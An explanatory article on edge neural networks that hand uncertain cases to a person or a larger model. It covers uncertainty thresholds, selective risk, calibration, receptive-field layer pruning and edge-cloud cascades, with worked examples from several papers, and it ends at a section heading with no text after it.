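# Neural networks on edge devices that ask a person when they are unsure

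## What it means for a network to ask when it is unsure

A neural network on a small device can answer most cases itself and hand the rest to a person. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, date the study of models that withhold some answers to 1970, and "reject option" is still the usual name for the idea. Schöning and Westerkamp (2023), in *AI-in-the-Loop*, proposed a version for embedded AI, meaning AI that runs inside a piece of equipment, in which the withheld cases go to a person.

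For every input, the device computes an uncertainty score, a number that should be high when the network's answer is likely to be wrong. If the score is above a fixed threshold, the network counts as "unsure", and the device "asks" by sending a request to a person.

### One part on the belt

For example, a battery-powered camera might sit above a conveyor belt that sorts bolts, nuts and washers. When a part comes along, a sensor wakes the camera, which takes a picture and shrinks it to 96 by 96 grey pixels. The picture is now a list of 9,216 numbers.

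A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions that turns such a list into one score per type of part. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. During training, which usually happens on a much larger computer, a program runs the network on thousands of pictures that people have labelled and adjusts the weights until the right label tends to get the highest score. The weights then stay fixed, and the developer copies them to the camera. Running the trained network on a new picture is called inference.

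The scores for this part might be 2.0 for bolt, 1.0 for nut and 0.1 for washer. A formula called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the sum of the three results.

p(bolt) = e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^1.0 + e^0.1) = 7.39 / 11.21 = 0.66

The network gives "bolt" 0.66, "nut" 0.24 and "washer" 0.10. The largest value, 0.66, is its confidence in its answer, "bolt". The simplest uncertainty score is 1 − 0.66 = 0.34. This is above the threshold of 0.10, so the device asks a person. If the raw scores for bolt, nut and washer had been 5.0, 1.0 and 0.5, the confidence would have been 0.97 and the uncertainty score 0.03, and the camera would have opened the gate to the bolt bin without asking anyone.

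To ask, the device diverts the part to a holding tray and sends the picture, with the two most likely labels, to an operator's tablet. If the operator taps "nut", the device opens the gate to the nut bin and logs the picture, the probabilities, the answer and the time. None of this changes the network. If nobody answers within, say, a minute, the device needs a fallback, such as a bin for unsorted parts.

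*RobustDefect-LLM* (Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya, August 2026) describes a prototype built around a network trained to distinguish six kinds of surface defect on steel. The system sends an image to a person when the network's confidence is below 0.90, or when the leading label is less than 0.10 ahead of the runner-up. Otherwise, a fixed rule assigns an action based on the type of defect, such as accept for scratches, rework for pitting, or reject for rolled-in scale. The system stores predictions and decisions in a database. The prototype shows this process working, but on an ordinary computer rather than an edge device, and with test images from a public collection rather than a production line.

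### Coverage, selective risk and calibration

Suppose the parts camera would get 50 parts in 1,000 wrong if it never asked the operator. With the threshold at 0.10, it answers 800 of them and gets 8 of those wrong. Coverage is the share of cases that the network answers itself, here 80%. Selective risk is the error rate on those cases, 8 in 800, or 1%. The operator sees the other 200, of which the network would have got 42 wrong and 158 right.

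*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) defines this formally. A selection function g(x) equals 1 when the network answers input x and 0 when it abstains. Coverage is the average of g. Selective risk is the average of loss × g, divided by coverage, where the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. In the example, selective risk is 0.008 / 0.80 = 0.01.

They also measured how coverage trades against selective risk. Their network sorted small photographs into ten categories and got about 6.5% wrong when it answered everything. When they set the threshold for a target error rate of 5%, coverage was 96%. A 2% target reduced coverage to 85%, and a 1% target reduced it to 79%. The measured error rate was at or below the target each time. So the network could avoid most of its errors by leaving about a fifth of the cases unanswered. Selective risk doesn't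 include the person's errors, though. If the operator at the belt mislabels 20 of the 200 parts, the whole system makes 28 errors in 1,000, which are the network's 8 plus the operator's 20.

The trade-off was much worse in the steel prototype. Its network classified 268 of 270 test images correctly, yet the system kept only 33 of them (12% coverage) and sent the other 237 to a person. All 33 were right, but Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya calculate that with so few cases the true accuracy could be as low as 89%. The 237 images sent to a person included both of the network's mistakes and 235 images that it had classified correctly.

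| Confidence | Images | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.60 | 14 | 50.6% | 85.7% |
| 0.60 to 0.90 | 223 | 79.9% | 100% |
| 0.90 and above | 33 | 93.1% | 100% |

This network is badly calibrated. A network is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches its observed accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example that of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. In the middle row of the table, all the predictions were right. The usual summary measure is the expected calibration error, which averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the rows, weighting each row by its number of images. For these three rows, it is about 19 percentage points.

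Here the confidence was too low, so the device took up the person's time with unnecessary questions. Guo and colleagues found the opposite problem in the larger networks of 2017, whose confidence was well above their accuracy. Overconfidence is more dangerous because the device then acts on wrong answers without asking.

The loop can still work when the network is badly calibrated, because a threshold only has to separate likely mistakes from the rest. Geifman and El-Yaniv point out that this requires a score that ranks cases in the right order. The steel network ranked its cases well, with both of its mistakes among the 14 images with the lowest confidence. A limit of 0.60 instead of 0.90 would have kept 256 of the 270 images without an error. But someone who must choose the limit before seeing the test images doesn't know where the mistakes will fall, and if the confidence figures can't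 be taken at face value, 0.90 is little more than a guess.

All these figures also assume that the inputs in use resemble those in training. When they differ, researchers call it distribution shift. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of test sets for this problem, includes tumour images from a new hospital and wildlife photographs from a new camera trap. For the parts camera, the cause could be a dusty lens, a new lamp or a supplier whose washers are a different colour. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya simulated distribution shift by adding blur, noise and changes of brightness to their test images. Accuracy fell from 99% to 88% at the mildest setting and to 39% at the next. They did not measure confidence in this test, so it is unknown whether the 0.90 rule would have caught the extra mistakes.

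Shift also undermines guarantees. Geifman and El-Yaniv can guarantee a maximum error rate with 99.9% probability, but only for new cases drawn from the same source as the ones used to set the threshold. Softmax probabilities also always add up to 1 across the types the network was trained on, so a coin that falls on the belt is still scored as some mixture of bolt, nut and washer. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish abstaining because a case is ambiguous, like a part seen at a bad angle, from abstaining because it is novel, like the coin. A score that detects ambiguous cases may miss novel ones.

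### Why the network runs on the device

An edge device is hardware that runs the network where the data are produced, such as a sensor, wearable, camera, robot or car. The smallest edge devices are microcontrollers, single-chip computers that typically have about 128 kilobytes of working memory and 1 megabyte of storage (Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues, 2025, *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning*). A phone has several gigabytes of working memory, tens of thousands of times as much, and draws a few watts when busy. The computer in a self-driving car may have tens of gigabytes and draw from tens of watts to a few hundred.

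The power figure commonly given for microcontrollers is a milliwatt or less, but that is an average over time. Zhang, Wijerathne and colleagues (2022), in *Power-Performance Characterization of TinyML Systems*, ran small networks on four microcontroller boards. On one board, a network that recognises two spoken words took 46 milliseconds and 5.1 millijoules per inference, or about 110 milliwatts while running. That board averages a milliwatt only if it runs the network once every five seconds and uses almost no power in between. Memory is also tight. A network that detects people in pictures did not fit into the same board's working memory, and the steel network, at 16 megabytes, is about sixteen times too big for the storage on any of the four boards.

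Zhang and colleagues and Somvanshi and colleagues give much the same reasons for running the network on the device despite these limits, rather than sending every picture to a large computer elsewhere. A reply from elsewhere may come too late for a gate on a belt or a brake in a car, and the delay may vary from day to day. The connection may also fail. And a picture that never leaves the device is hard for anyone else to misuse, which matters more for a camera in a hospital ward than for one above a box of washers.

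Both papers also list energy as a reason for local inference, but the strength of that reason depends on what the device would otherwise send. *Design-Space Exploration of Distributed Neural Networks in Low-Power Wearable Nodes* (2025) reports that a Bluetooth Low Energy transmission uses about 19 nanojoules per bit. At that rate, sending the camera's small grey picture takes about 1.4 millijoules, less than a single run of the two-word speech network. An uncompressed colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels takes about 23 millijoules. Saving battery is therefore a weak reason for local inference if the device would send one thumbnail at a time over a short distance, but a strong one if it would stream video.

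Asking a person about a case gives up the advantages of processing it on the device. The picture leaves the device, the reply takes seconds or minutes, and without a connection there is no reply. These drawbacks are smaller when an operator stands next to the camera, but a camera on a remote pipeline has no operator nearby.

### Other ways of involving people

Answering a device's requests is easy to confuse with labelling training data. A labeller's answer helps train a future network but doesn't move a part into a bin. The two tasks look even more alike in active learning, where the learning program sends a person only the examples it is least certain about. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) describes the people in such schemes as data-labelling oracles. Active learning can use the same uncertainty score as the device, but no part waits in a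 tray for the answer. An engineer can also use the camera's log for active learning, in which case one tap by the operator both sorts the part and labels a training example.

Under continuous supervision, a person decides when to intervene instead of waiting for the device to ask. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a taxonomy of human involvement in running systems, uses "human-on-the-loop" for an arrangement in which the system produces its output by default and a person can prevent, change or override it. A supervisor at the belt watches every part, while an operator who waits for requests sees only what the device sends. The difference matters most for confident mistakes, because the 8 wrong answers among the 800 never reach the operator's tablet, but a supervisor might notice them.

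Some requests go to another model instead of a person. In *Low-Regret and Low-Complexity Learning for Hierarchical Inference* (2025), the device sends the cases it is unsure about to a larger network on a nearby server. Deferral is the general word for passing a case on, whether to a person or to another model.

### Two opposite meanings of "AI-in-the-loop"

Schöning and Westerkamp start from a process with a user in its main loop and put the network in the user's place. The network does most of the work, and the user helps when the network reports difficulty. Natarajan and colleagues use the same term, "AI-in-the-loop", for the reverse. In their example, a physician prescribes steroids for a knee injury, a program points out that the patient is diabetic, and the physician decides what to do. The person is in control, and the process would exist without the AI. They would call the parts camera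 "human-in-the-loop", since their table of examples lists the detection of known product defects under that heading.

More recent papers often follow them. *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (2026) defines human-in-the-loop as AI that works by itself and escalates low-confidence cases, which is Schöning and Westerkamp's idea under the other name. The paper then opts for the arrangement with the planner in charge. Factory inspection has both kinds too. In *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment* (2026), the software marks possible defects, but the inspector decides whether to accept or reject each part. "Human in the loop" is no more reliable as a label, and *Humanwashing* (2026) calls a typical definition of it so vague that it means practically nothing.

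The two arrangements differ in what happens when no person is available. The parts camera keeps sorting, except for the parts in the tray, while the inspection software keeps marking defects but nobody accepts or rejects the parts. From here on, AI-in-the-loop inference means the parts camera's arrangement, in which the network does the task and asks a person only when its uncertainty score is too high.

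Schöning and Westerkamp expect that having networks ask a person when they are unsure will make embedded AI more reliable and explainable. Their critics would rather keep a person in charge throughout, pass doubtful cases to a larger model, or build devices that never need to ask. Much of the dispute is about whether the uncertainty score rises when the network is wrong, especially on inputs unlike its training data, and whether a chip with a few hundred kilobytes of memory can compute a good score. People also disagree about where to set the threshold for asking, which depends on how harmful a mistake is compared with the burden of a request, and about whether the person answers the hard cases any better than the network would have. It is unclear whether a picture and two labels on a tablet explain anything. One operator may also be unable to keep up with five hundred cameras if a change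 of lamps makes them all send requests on the same morning.

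## The case for letting the network work and ask a person

A network that sorts 95% of parts correctly may still be unusable in a factory, because nobody knows in advance which parts it will get wrong. Schöning and Westerkamp argue that rare cases like these, which a network can't handle reliably, prevent many embedded tasks from being fully automated. If a device could pass these cases to a person through a minimal interface, companies could safely deploy products sooner, without first solving every rare case.

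Waiting for a better network can take a long time. Suppose a bolt so greasy that it looks like a nut passes the parts camera twice a year. Collecting a hundred pictures of such bolts for training would take fifty years. A developer could photograph greasy bolts on purpose, but only after someone has realised that grease can cause mistakes. An operator may well recognise the bolt the first time it appears.

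Asking can also bring a mediocre network within a required error rate. In the earlier example, it cut the errors from 50 to 28 in 1,000 parts. If the factory accepts up to 30, the camera can start work now, and the operator looks at 200 parts instead of 1,000. If the factory accepts only 10, the operator can make only 2 errors, because the camera makes 8 on its own. The operator would then have to judge 99% of the parts that the network finds hardest correctly.

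### From lighter networks to reliable ones

Schöning and Westerkamp divide the development of an AI application into six steps: finding an idea and data, selecting the data, cleaning them, choosing an architecture, training the network and installing it on the device. The architecture is how many layers of calculation the network has and how they connect. Developers usually lack an interactive tool for choosing an architecture, so Schöning and Westerkamp propose one that marks layers that contribute nothing.

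The rest of their argument builds on that tool. Without the useless layers, the network is lighter, which leaves room on the device for an interface. Through the interface, the user contributes expertise that the network lacks, so the device makes fewer mistakes. The device also becomes easier to understand because it involves the user where it has difficulty.

A lighter network helps more when the interface runs on the same device. A machine with its own touchscreen has to draw pictures and react to taps while the network is running, so any reduction in the network's load is useful. The parts camera only sends a picture and two labels to the operator's tablet, which runs the interface.

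A user's expertise helps only if they can solve the task from what the device shows them. Schöning and Kruse (2025), in *Compliance of AI Systems*, reuse the six steps to work out where European law affects embedded AI. They advise developers with a new task to ask whether a human could do it with the selected data, but add that the choice of data can be more adventurous later. A network might learn to detect a worn bearing from vibration readings that mean nothing to an operator. Showing the operator those readings would be pointless, although the operator might still walk over and listen to the machine.

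"Explainable" also has two meanings here. Schöning and Kruse distinguish methods that examine the architecture and the results of training from methods that examine decisions during operation. Marking useless layers helps a developer understand the architecture, but it doesn't help the operator understand why the network was unsure between "bolt" and "nut". The claim that asking makes a device explainable therefore needs separate tests.

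### How a layer becomes unproductive

*Should You Go Deeper?* (Richter, Schöning and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method for finding useless layers in convolutional networks, a common type for pictures. A convolutional layer slides a small window, often 3 by 3 positions, across its input and computes new numbers from the values inside it. The next layer does the same with those numbers, so each of its results depends on a larger patch of the original picture. The width of this patch in pixels is the layer's receptive field.

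Many networks also contain pooling layers, which shrink the data, for instance by keeping only the largest number in each block of 2 by 2. After such a layer, neighbouring positions lie twice as far apart in the original picture, so later windows cover more of it. The receptive field r of layer l follows from that of the layer before:

r(l) = r(l−1) + (k(l) − 1) × g(1) × g(2) × … × g(l−1), with r(0) = 1

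Here k is the width of the window and g is the stride, the number of positions the window moves at a time. The first layer has no earlier strides, so the product is 1.

VGG11, an older image classifier, has eight convolutional layers with windows of width 3 and stride 1, and five pooling layers with windows of width 2 and stride 2. The first convolution has a receptive field of 1 + 2 × 1 = 3 pixels. The pooling layer after it adds 1 × 1 and reaches 4. The second convolution adds 2 × 2 and reaches 8. The whole stack looks like this:

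| Layer | Window width | Product of earlier strides | Field on entry | Field on exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Pooling | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Convolution 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Pooling | 2 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Convolution 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 18 |
| Convolution 4 | 3 | 4 | 18 | 26 |
| Pooling | 2 | 4 | 26 | 30 |
| Convolution 5 | 3 | 8 | 30 | 46 |
| Convolution 6 | 3 | 8 | 46 | 62 |
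| Pooling | 2 | 8 | 62 | 70 |
| Convolution 7 | 3 | 16 | 70 | 102 |
| Convolution 8 | 3 | 16 | 102 | 134 |
| Pooling | 2 | 16 | 134 | 150 |

Richter and colleagues predict that a layer is unproductive if each of its inputs already covers an area larger than the picture, because the layer can't take in any new part of the picture. With pictures 32 pixels wide, the inputs to convolution 5 of VGG11 each cover 30 pixels, so that layer can still add something. The inputs to convolution 6 each cover 46 pixels, so it and the two convolutions after it are unproductive by this rule. Richter and colleagues call convolution 6 the border layer. The three unproductive layers hold about 7.1 million of the 9.2 million weights in VGG11's convolutions. With the parts camera's 96-pixel pictures, only convolution 8 would be unproductive.

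To test the prediction, Richter and colleagues trained four VGG networks on photographs 32 pixels wide. They then fitted a simple classifier to each layer's output to see how well that output alone separated the categories. Accuracy rose from layer to layer up to the border layer and then stopped rising. The same happened with a second collection of photographs of the same size. In networks where the data can take several routes, the border depended on the route with the smallest receptive field.

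They also replaced all the unproductive layers with a simple output stage and trained each shortened network ten times. Average accuracy improved in every architecture they tried, even though the shortened networks had fewer weights and needed fewer calculations. A developer can do this analysis before any training, since it needs only the architecture and the size of the picture.

The rule is still a simplification. A receptive field 46 pixels wide covers all of a 32-pixel-wide picture when centered in the middle but not on a corner. Richter and Pal (2022), in *Receptive Field Refinement for Convolutional Neural Networks Reliably Improves Predictive Performance*, concede that the analysis oversimplifies what happens inside a network, and cite evidence that the area influencing a result is substantially smaller than the formula gives. They rely on the analysis because its predictions have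 held up in experiments.

### How much lighter the networks become

The savings in the 2021 experiments were large partly because the pictures were small. Richter and Pal point out that developers usually design such networks for larger pictures, so the wasted layers were not a flaw in the original designs. A developer who starts with a network suited to small pictures has fewer wasted layers to remove.

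Edge devices often use small pictures, though. Schöning and Westerkamp list the smallest picture width at which each of 34 ready-made networks can use all its layers. VGG11 needs 150 pixels, the last figure in the table above, and MobileNet, which was designed for phones, needs 315. Only 5 of the 34 could use all their layers on 96-pixel pictures.

Richter and Pal found that the networks had underused layers even at the picture sizes they were designed for. They tried two remedies on EfficientNet-B0, a network built for efficiency, and measured accuracy on a standard collection of photographs.

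| Version of EfficientNet-B0 | Accuracy | Weights | Operations per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.1% | 5.3 million | 0.42 billion |
| Fewer but wider layers | 78.3% | 5.5 million | 0.72 billion |
| Less shrinking of the data | 78.5% | 5.3 million | 1.78 billion |

Both of Richter and Pal's versions are more accurate than the original with roughly the same number of weights, but they need 1.7 or 4.2 times as many calculations per picture. In 2021, Richter and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they removed two early shrinking steps from a network called ResNet18. Its accuracy on small photographs rose from 84.6% to 92.0%, but it needed fourteen times as many calculations.

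A developer can use the analysis to make a network lighter or more accurate. Schöning and Westerkamp's argument holds only if the developer deletes layers without using the saved calculation elsewhere. On a battery-powered camera, a gain of one percentage point in accuracy would rarely justify four times the calculation.

### The study with 16 students

Schöning and Westerkamp tested with 16 students whether colour coding helps people choose between architectures. Without the colours, 11 students (68.8%) judged an 18-layer network to be the most accurate. With the colours, 8 students (50%) picked the correct one, which had 17 layers. As the network to try first, 68.8% chose one with 11 layers.

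The colours seem to have helped. If all 16 students answered both times, at most 5 picked the 17-layer network, the right answer, without the colours, and at least 3 more picked it with them. But half the students still chose wrongly with the colours, which hardly supports the paper's claim that users can instantly tell which architecture to train first. With so few participants, the share who would choose correctly in a larger group could be anywhere from about 25% to 75%. The preference for the 11-layer network is also hard to interpret, because starting with a small network is sensible if training is expensive, even when a larger one would be more accurate.

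This was a test of the design tool, with students acting as developers. The paper reports no experiment in which a network asks a person about a case, so it doesn't measure how often a device would ask, whether the answers would be right, or whether users would understand the device better. The evidence supports the first step of the argument, that a developer can find and remove useless layers, but the gains in reliability and explainability are still predictions.

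### Later work on the loop

Julius Schöning has kept working on AI-in-the-loop, which his IEEE Vehicular Technology Society profile lists as the focus of his professorship at Osnabrück University of Applied Sciences. Later in 2023 he proposed it for control systems, along with two controller designs that need no person, but again without a test. The 2025 work on legal compliance doesn't include an implementation of the loop either, and no later publication by the group appears to report a device that asks when it is unsure.

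*AI-Supported Assessment of Load Safety* (Schöning and Kruse, 2023) describes the nearest thing to a working example, a system for checking photographs of truck loads. A logistics company wants to know whether staff have secured the cargo before a truck leaves, but some of the photographs are too dark or blurred, or don't show the whole cargo hold. A network first removes the unusable photographs, and then a person or a second network judges whether the load is safe. Of the 5,712 photographs in the collection, 1,544 were unusable.

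In the first stage, the smallest of three networks did best, with 98% recall (the share of relevant photographs that it found) and 95% precision (the share of its finds that were right). The two larger networks reached at most 94% recall and 92% precision. This fits the case for lighter networks. However, the smallest network was the least accurate of the three in checks during training, so the ranking is uncertain.

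The networks were much worse at judging safety. One recognised 72 of 100 safe loads but classed 63 of 100 unsafe ones as safe. The best result was 0.20 on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Schöning and Kruse attribute this partly to borderline loads, and conclude that a human operator still has to supervise the system.

The system doesn't select which photographs to send to a person, so if a person does the second stage, they judge every usable photograph, including the clear cases. With AI-in-the-loop inference, the person wouldn't have to judge the clear cases, but these networks were too inaccurate for that. The choice of person would matter too, because the 2,355 photographs labelled unsafe showed loads that warehouse staff had passed as safe before a later inspection found otherwise.

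## The case for a person in charge, a larger model, or no request at all

Natarajan and colleagues would put a person in charge of some tasks even if networks were far more accurate than those in the truck-load system. Other researchers agree that the network should hand over its hard cases, but would send them to a larger model. Some control engineers would avoid requests and build a machine that stays safe when its network is wrong.

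### A person who decides every case

Natarajan and colleagues argue that a system that decides by itself and one that supports a person need different kinds of trust and different tests.

When the AI decides, the people advising it may be biased or give false advice on purpose, so the system has to estimate how credible each adviser is. If a person decides instead, they have to judge the AI and need to see how it reached its suggestion. Natarajan and colleagues add that people are unlikely to trust a system that contradicts their expectations. An inspector who already believes a part is good may dismiss a correct warning, even from an accurate network.

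For the same reason, they consider accuracy an insufficient test when a person is in charge. A program's warnings to physicians might be right 95% of the time and still help no patients, because the physicians ignore them or already knew about the problem. The developer has to measure the final outcome, such as patients' health, with and without the AI. Natarajan and colleagues call such comparisons, in which the tester removes one component to see what changes, useful for autonomous systems and essential for those with a person in charge. They also want developers to ask beforehand whether a task that people already perform needs AI.

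They give examples of where they would use each arrangement:

| Field | The AI decides, with human oversight | A person decides, with AI support |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Early diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease | Choosing a treatment plan |
| Driving | Planning a route | Driving in dense city traffic |
| Manufacturing | Detecting known defects | Designing quality assurance |
| Logistics | Forecasting shipping costs | Managing inventory |
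| Education | Grading assignments | Updating the curriculum |

Their principle is that automation works best in well-defined contexts, while people are most needed in contexts that nobody has defined yet or that nobody can define. One kind of context often contains the other. For example, spotting drug interactions is well defined enough to automate, but it is part of medical diagnosis, which is not.

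Natarajan and colleagues therefore disagree with Schöning and Westerkamp less than their opposite uses of "AI-in-the-loop" suggest. Natarajan and colleagues would let the parts camera sort bolts, and in their grading example an instructor reviews the uncertain cases, which is AI-in-the-loop inference in Schöning and Westerkamp's sense. The difference is that Natarajan and colleagues assign whole tasks to one arrangement or the other in advance, whereas an uncertainty score sorts individual cases during operation. Assigning tasks in advance has a weakness, because even a well-defined task can produce a case that nobody defined, such as a coin on the belt. An uncertainty score may also fail to flag the coin. Natarajan and colleagues make a design argument and report no experiment, so their table is a set of judgements.

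*Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* describes a working system with a person in charge. British planning authorities must publish planning application documents, but data-protection law requires them to protect personal information. A commercial model that reads text and images suggests each document's title, date and scale. It also lists names, addresses and signatures that may need blacking out, and marks features such as the north arrow on a site plan. An officer confirms or corrects the suggestions, and the software blacks out nothing until the officer has confirmed it. Four authorities, which handle between 2,000 and 6,000 applications a year, began a pilot in autumn 2025.

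The developers, Malmqvist and Barber, chose this design to keep legal accountability with the officers. They report that in an earlier trial in a controlled setting, with a collection of 440 documents, the median time per document fell from 65 to 35 seconds and users accepted 92% of the suggestions. If those times are typical, 1,000 documents take an officer about 10 hours instead of 18. A system that handled 80% of documents alone and left the other 200 to an officer without assistance would take less than 4 hours of the officer's time, about 6 hours less than keeping the officer in charge of all 1,000.

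An officer who confirms every suggestion can also miss details that the model didn't find. In the trial, the model found 97% of names, 94% of addresses and 92% of signatures. The officer works through a list of what the model found, so the details it missed, like the parts camera's confident mistakes, are never flagged for a person to check. The authority publishes them unless the officer also reads the document.

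*Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* compares the model's detection rate with that of older software, but doesn't report whether officers let through more or less personal information with the system than without it. By Natarajan and colleagues' standard, the second comparison is the one that matters. A 92% acceptance rate can't replace it, since officers who approved suggestions without looking would accept even more.

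### A larger model for the hard cases

The simplest way to involve a larger model is to put it in the operator's place. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) describes a version in which the device applies a confidence threshold as before, but sends inputs that score below it to a model in a data centre. Engineers call this a cascade. A server can answer at night, doesn't get tired, and needs no interface that a person can understand.

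This rule does not guarantee that the answers kept on the device are reliable. *Reliable Inference in Edge-Cloud Model Cascades via Conformal Alignment* (2025) instead uses a statistical test to choose which cases the device may keep. The test is meant to ensure that, on average, a chosen share of the device's answers meet the cloud model's standard. A stricter standard generally means sending more cases to the cloud or giving longer lists of possible answers.

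*Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) applies a cascade to agents, programs in which a language model works through a task step by step. At each step, the model writes some reasoning and then an action, such as a search query or a command to a robot. The model on the device has 7 billion weights and needs about 14 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per weight. It might fit on the computer in a car, but not on a phone with several gigabytes of memory, let alone on the parts camera.

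#### How the device decides to stop and hand over

After every 16 tokens of reasoning, a small classifier called a probe reads some of the model's internal numbers and estimates whether the choice of action has settled. To train it, Farzaneh and Simeone recorded complete runs and cut the reasoning short at many points, forcing the model to act each time. They counted a point as settled if the action there and at every later point matched the final one. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the device ends the reasoning and has the model write its action.

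The device then computes an uncertainty score from the probabilities p that the model gave to the L tokens of the action:

U = −(1/L) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_L)

Farzaneh and Simeone call this perplexity, although it is the logarithm of perplexity. Dividing by L prevents long actions from looking uncertain just because they are long. For an action of three tokens with probabilities 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, the score is (0.051 + 0.105 + 0.223) / 3 = 0.127. With probabilities 0.99, 0.97 and 0.95, it is 0.031. The threshold for the arithmetic problems in the tests was 0.088, so the device would send the first case to the larger model and use its own action in the second. The larger model receives the whole history of the task and chooses the action for that step.

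The two thresholds affect each other because cutting the reasoning short may leave the model less certain of its action, which causes more requests to the cloud. Farzaneh and Simeone therefore calibrated them together. They ran the system with many pairs of thresholds on a set of trial tasks and kept the pairs that passed statistical tests for both a minimum success rate and a maximum of 70% of steps sent to the cloud. From these, they chose the pair that needed the least reasoning. The tests use a method called Learn-Then-Test, which ensures with 90% probability that the chosen pair meets both limits on new tasks of the same kind. If no pair passes, the device reasons at full length and sends nothing to the cloud, which stays within the limit on requests but may miss the minimum success rate.

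#### What the larger model added

The most complete results are for school arithmetic and short programming problems. The larger model had 14 billion weights for arithmetic and 32 billion for programming. The minimum success rates were 85.5% for arithmetic and 69% for programming.

| Method | Arithmetic: correct | Sent to cloud | Tokens on device | Programming: correct | Sent to cloud | Tokens on device |
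|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, full reasoning | 85.2% | 0% | 173 | 71.9% | 0% | 1,183 |
| Small model, shortened reasoning | 85.2% | 0% | 18 | 62.0% | 0% | 422 |
| Larger model for everything | 90.6% | 100% | – | 81.0% | 100% | – |
| Full reasoning, unsure cases sent | 86.4% | 8.2% | 173 | 77.9% | 78.6% | 1,206 |
| Think Short, Defer Smart | 89.0% | 25.5% | 18 | 71.4% | 34.6% | 422 |

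On arithmetic, the combined method came close to the larger model's accuracy while sending it only a quarter of the problems. On programming, it was no more accurate than the small model reasoning at full length without help. The device saved about 760 tokens of reasoning per programming problem by passing a third of the problems to a model more than four times as large as its own.

Farzaneh and Simeone also tested questions that require facts from two passages, and a household robot simulated in text with four rooms. They built the simulation because their models almost never completed the tasks in a harder standard test. The required minimum success rates were 22% for the questions and 52% for the robot. In both tests, only the two methods that send unsure cases to the cloud met the minimum without exceeding the 70% limit, and the combined method succeeded more often than the one with full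 reasoning. Shortening the reasoning without a larger model to fall back on severely reduced the robot's success rate.

The combined method cut reasoning on the device by 43% on the two-passage questions (742 tokens instead of 1,312), 64% on the robot tasks, 65% on programming and 90% on arithmetic, compared with sending unsure cases after full reasoning. These figures leave out the larger model's reasoning, which averaged 741 tokens per arithmetic problem. If the problems sent to it took that average, and each of its tokens took twice the computation because it has twice as many weights, the combined method would use the equivalent of about 396 small-model tokens per arithmetic problem. Sending unsure cases after full reasoning would use about 295, and the small model alone would use 173. The combined method therefore saves the device's battery and time but probably increases total computation.

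A fixed limit on reasoning also did well in a separate comparison on arithmetic. Stopping after 80 tokens gave 93.3% correct answers and sent 15.9% of problems to the cloud. The probe gave 91.3% correct answers and sent 22.1%, but used only 17 tokens. A device with a poor connection might be better off with the fixed limit.

#### When more reasoning hides a mistake

The combined method rests partly on Farzaneh and Simeone's finding that the small model became more confident in wrong answers as it reasoned. On the arithmetic problems it got wrong, its average uncertainty score fell steadily. When the probe would have stopped the reasoning, the score was still above the threshold, so the device would have sent the problem to the larger model. By the end of the reasoning, the score was below the threshold, and the device would have acted on the wrong answer.

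A device that reasons longer before deciding whether to ask a person may also ask less often when it is wrong. But the finding covers only wrong answers. If the score falls just as much on right answers, it still ranks the cases in the same order, and a lower threshold would restore the missing requests. On the programming problems, by contrast, the device sent 79% to the cloud with full reasoning and 35% with shortened reasoning. Both versions used the same threshold in the one run that Farzaneh and Simeone report in detail. More reasoning can thus reduce requests on some tasks and increase them on others, so a developer has to set the threshold with the length of reasoning that the device will use in practice.

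#### Mistakes that both models make

A larger model is useful only where it is right and the small one is wrong. Farzaneh and Simeone counted how often that happened on 1,300 arithmetic problems:

| | Larger model right | Larger model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Small model right | 1,026 | 73 |
| Small model wrong | 147 | 54 |

A perfect rule would send the larger model only the 147 problems that it alone could solve, which would raise accuracy from 84.5% to 95.8%. Sending it any of the 73 problems that only the smaller model could solve would turn a right answer into a wrong one.

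The 54 problems that neither model solved are the best argument here for keeping a person available. The larger model was wrong on 10% of all problems, but on 27% of those that the small model got wrong. Hard problems are hard for both models, which may also share weaknesses because they belong to the same family. A person may make different mistakes, although these experiments included no people.

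*Reliable LLM-Based Edge-Cloud-Expert Cascades for Telecom Knowledge Systems* (Hou, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that answers technical questions about telecommunications using a model on the device, a larger model in the cloud and a human expert. The system measures the device model's confidence and how much its answers disagree across slightly different versions of the model or wordings of the question. Strong disagreement suggests that the model lacks the knowledge, so the system sends the question to the cloud model. If the answers agree but confidence is low, the question may be ambiguous, so it goes straight to the expert. The system applies the same two tests to the cloud model and sends the question to the expert if it fails either.

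For the parts camera, this would mean sending a coin to the larger model and a bolt photographed at a bad angle to the operator. That makes sense if the operator can pick up the bolt and turn it over, but it makes much less sense if the operator sees only the same bad picture.

In Hou and colleagues' experiments, the cascade met the target of disagreeing with the expert on at most 30% of questions, which neither model did alone, and it cost less than sending every question to the expert. But they counted the expert's answers as correct by definition, so the experiments can't show whether an expert helps. They also set the cost of an expert's answer at 10, against 7 for the cloud model and 1.5 for the device. If experts cost a hundred times as much as a model, as they easily might, each unnecessary request would add far more to the total cost.

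### A machine that never has to ask

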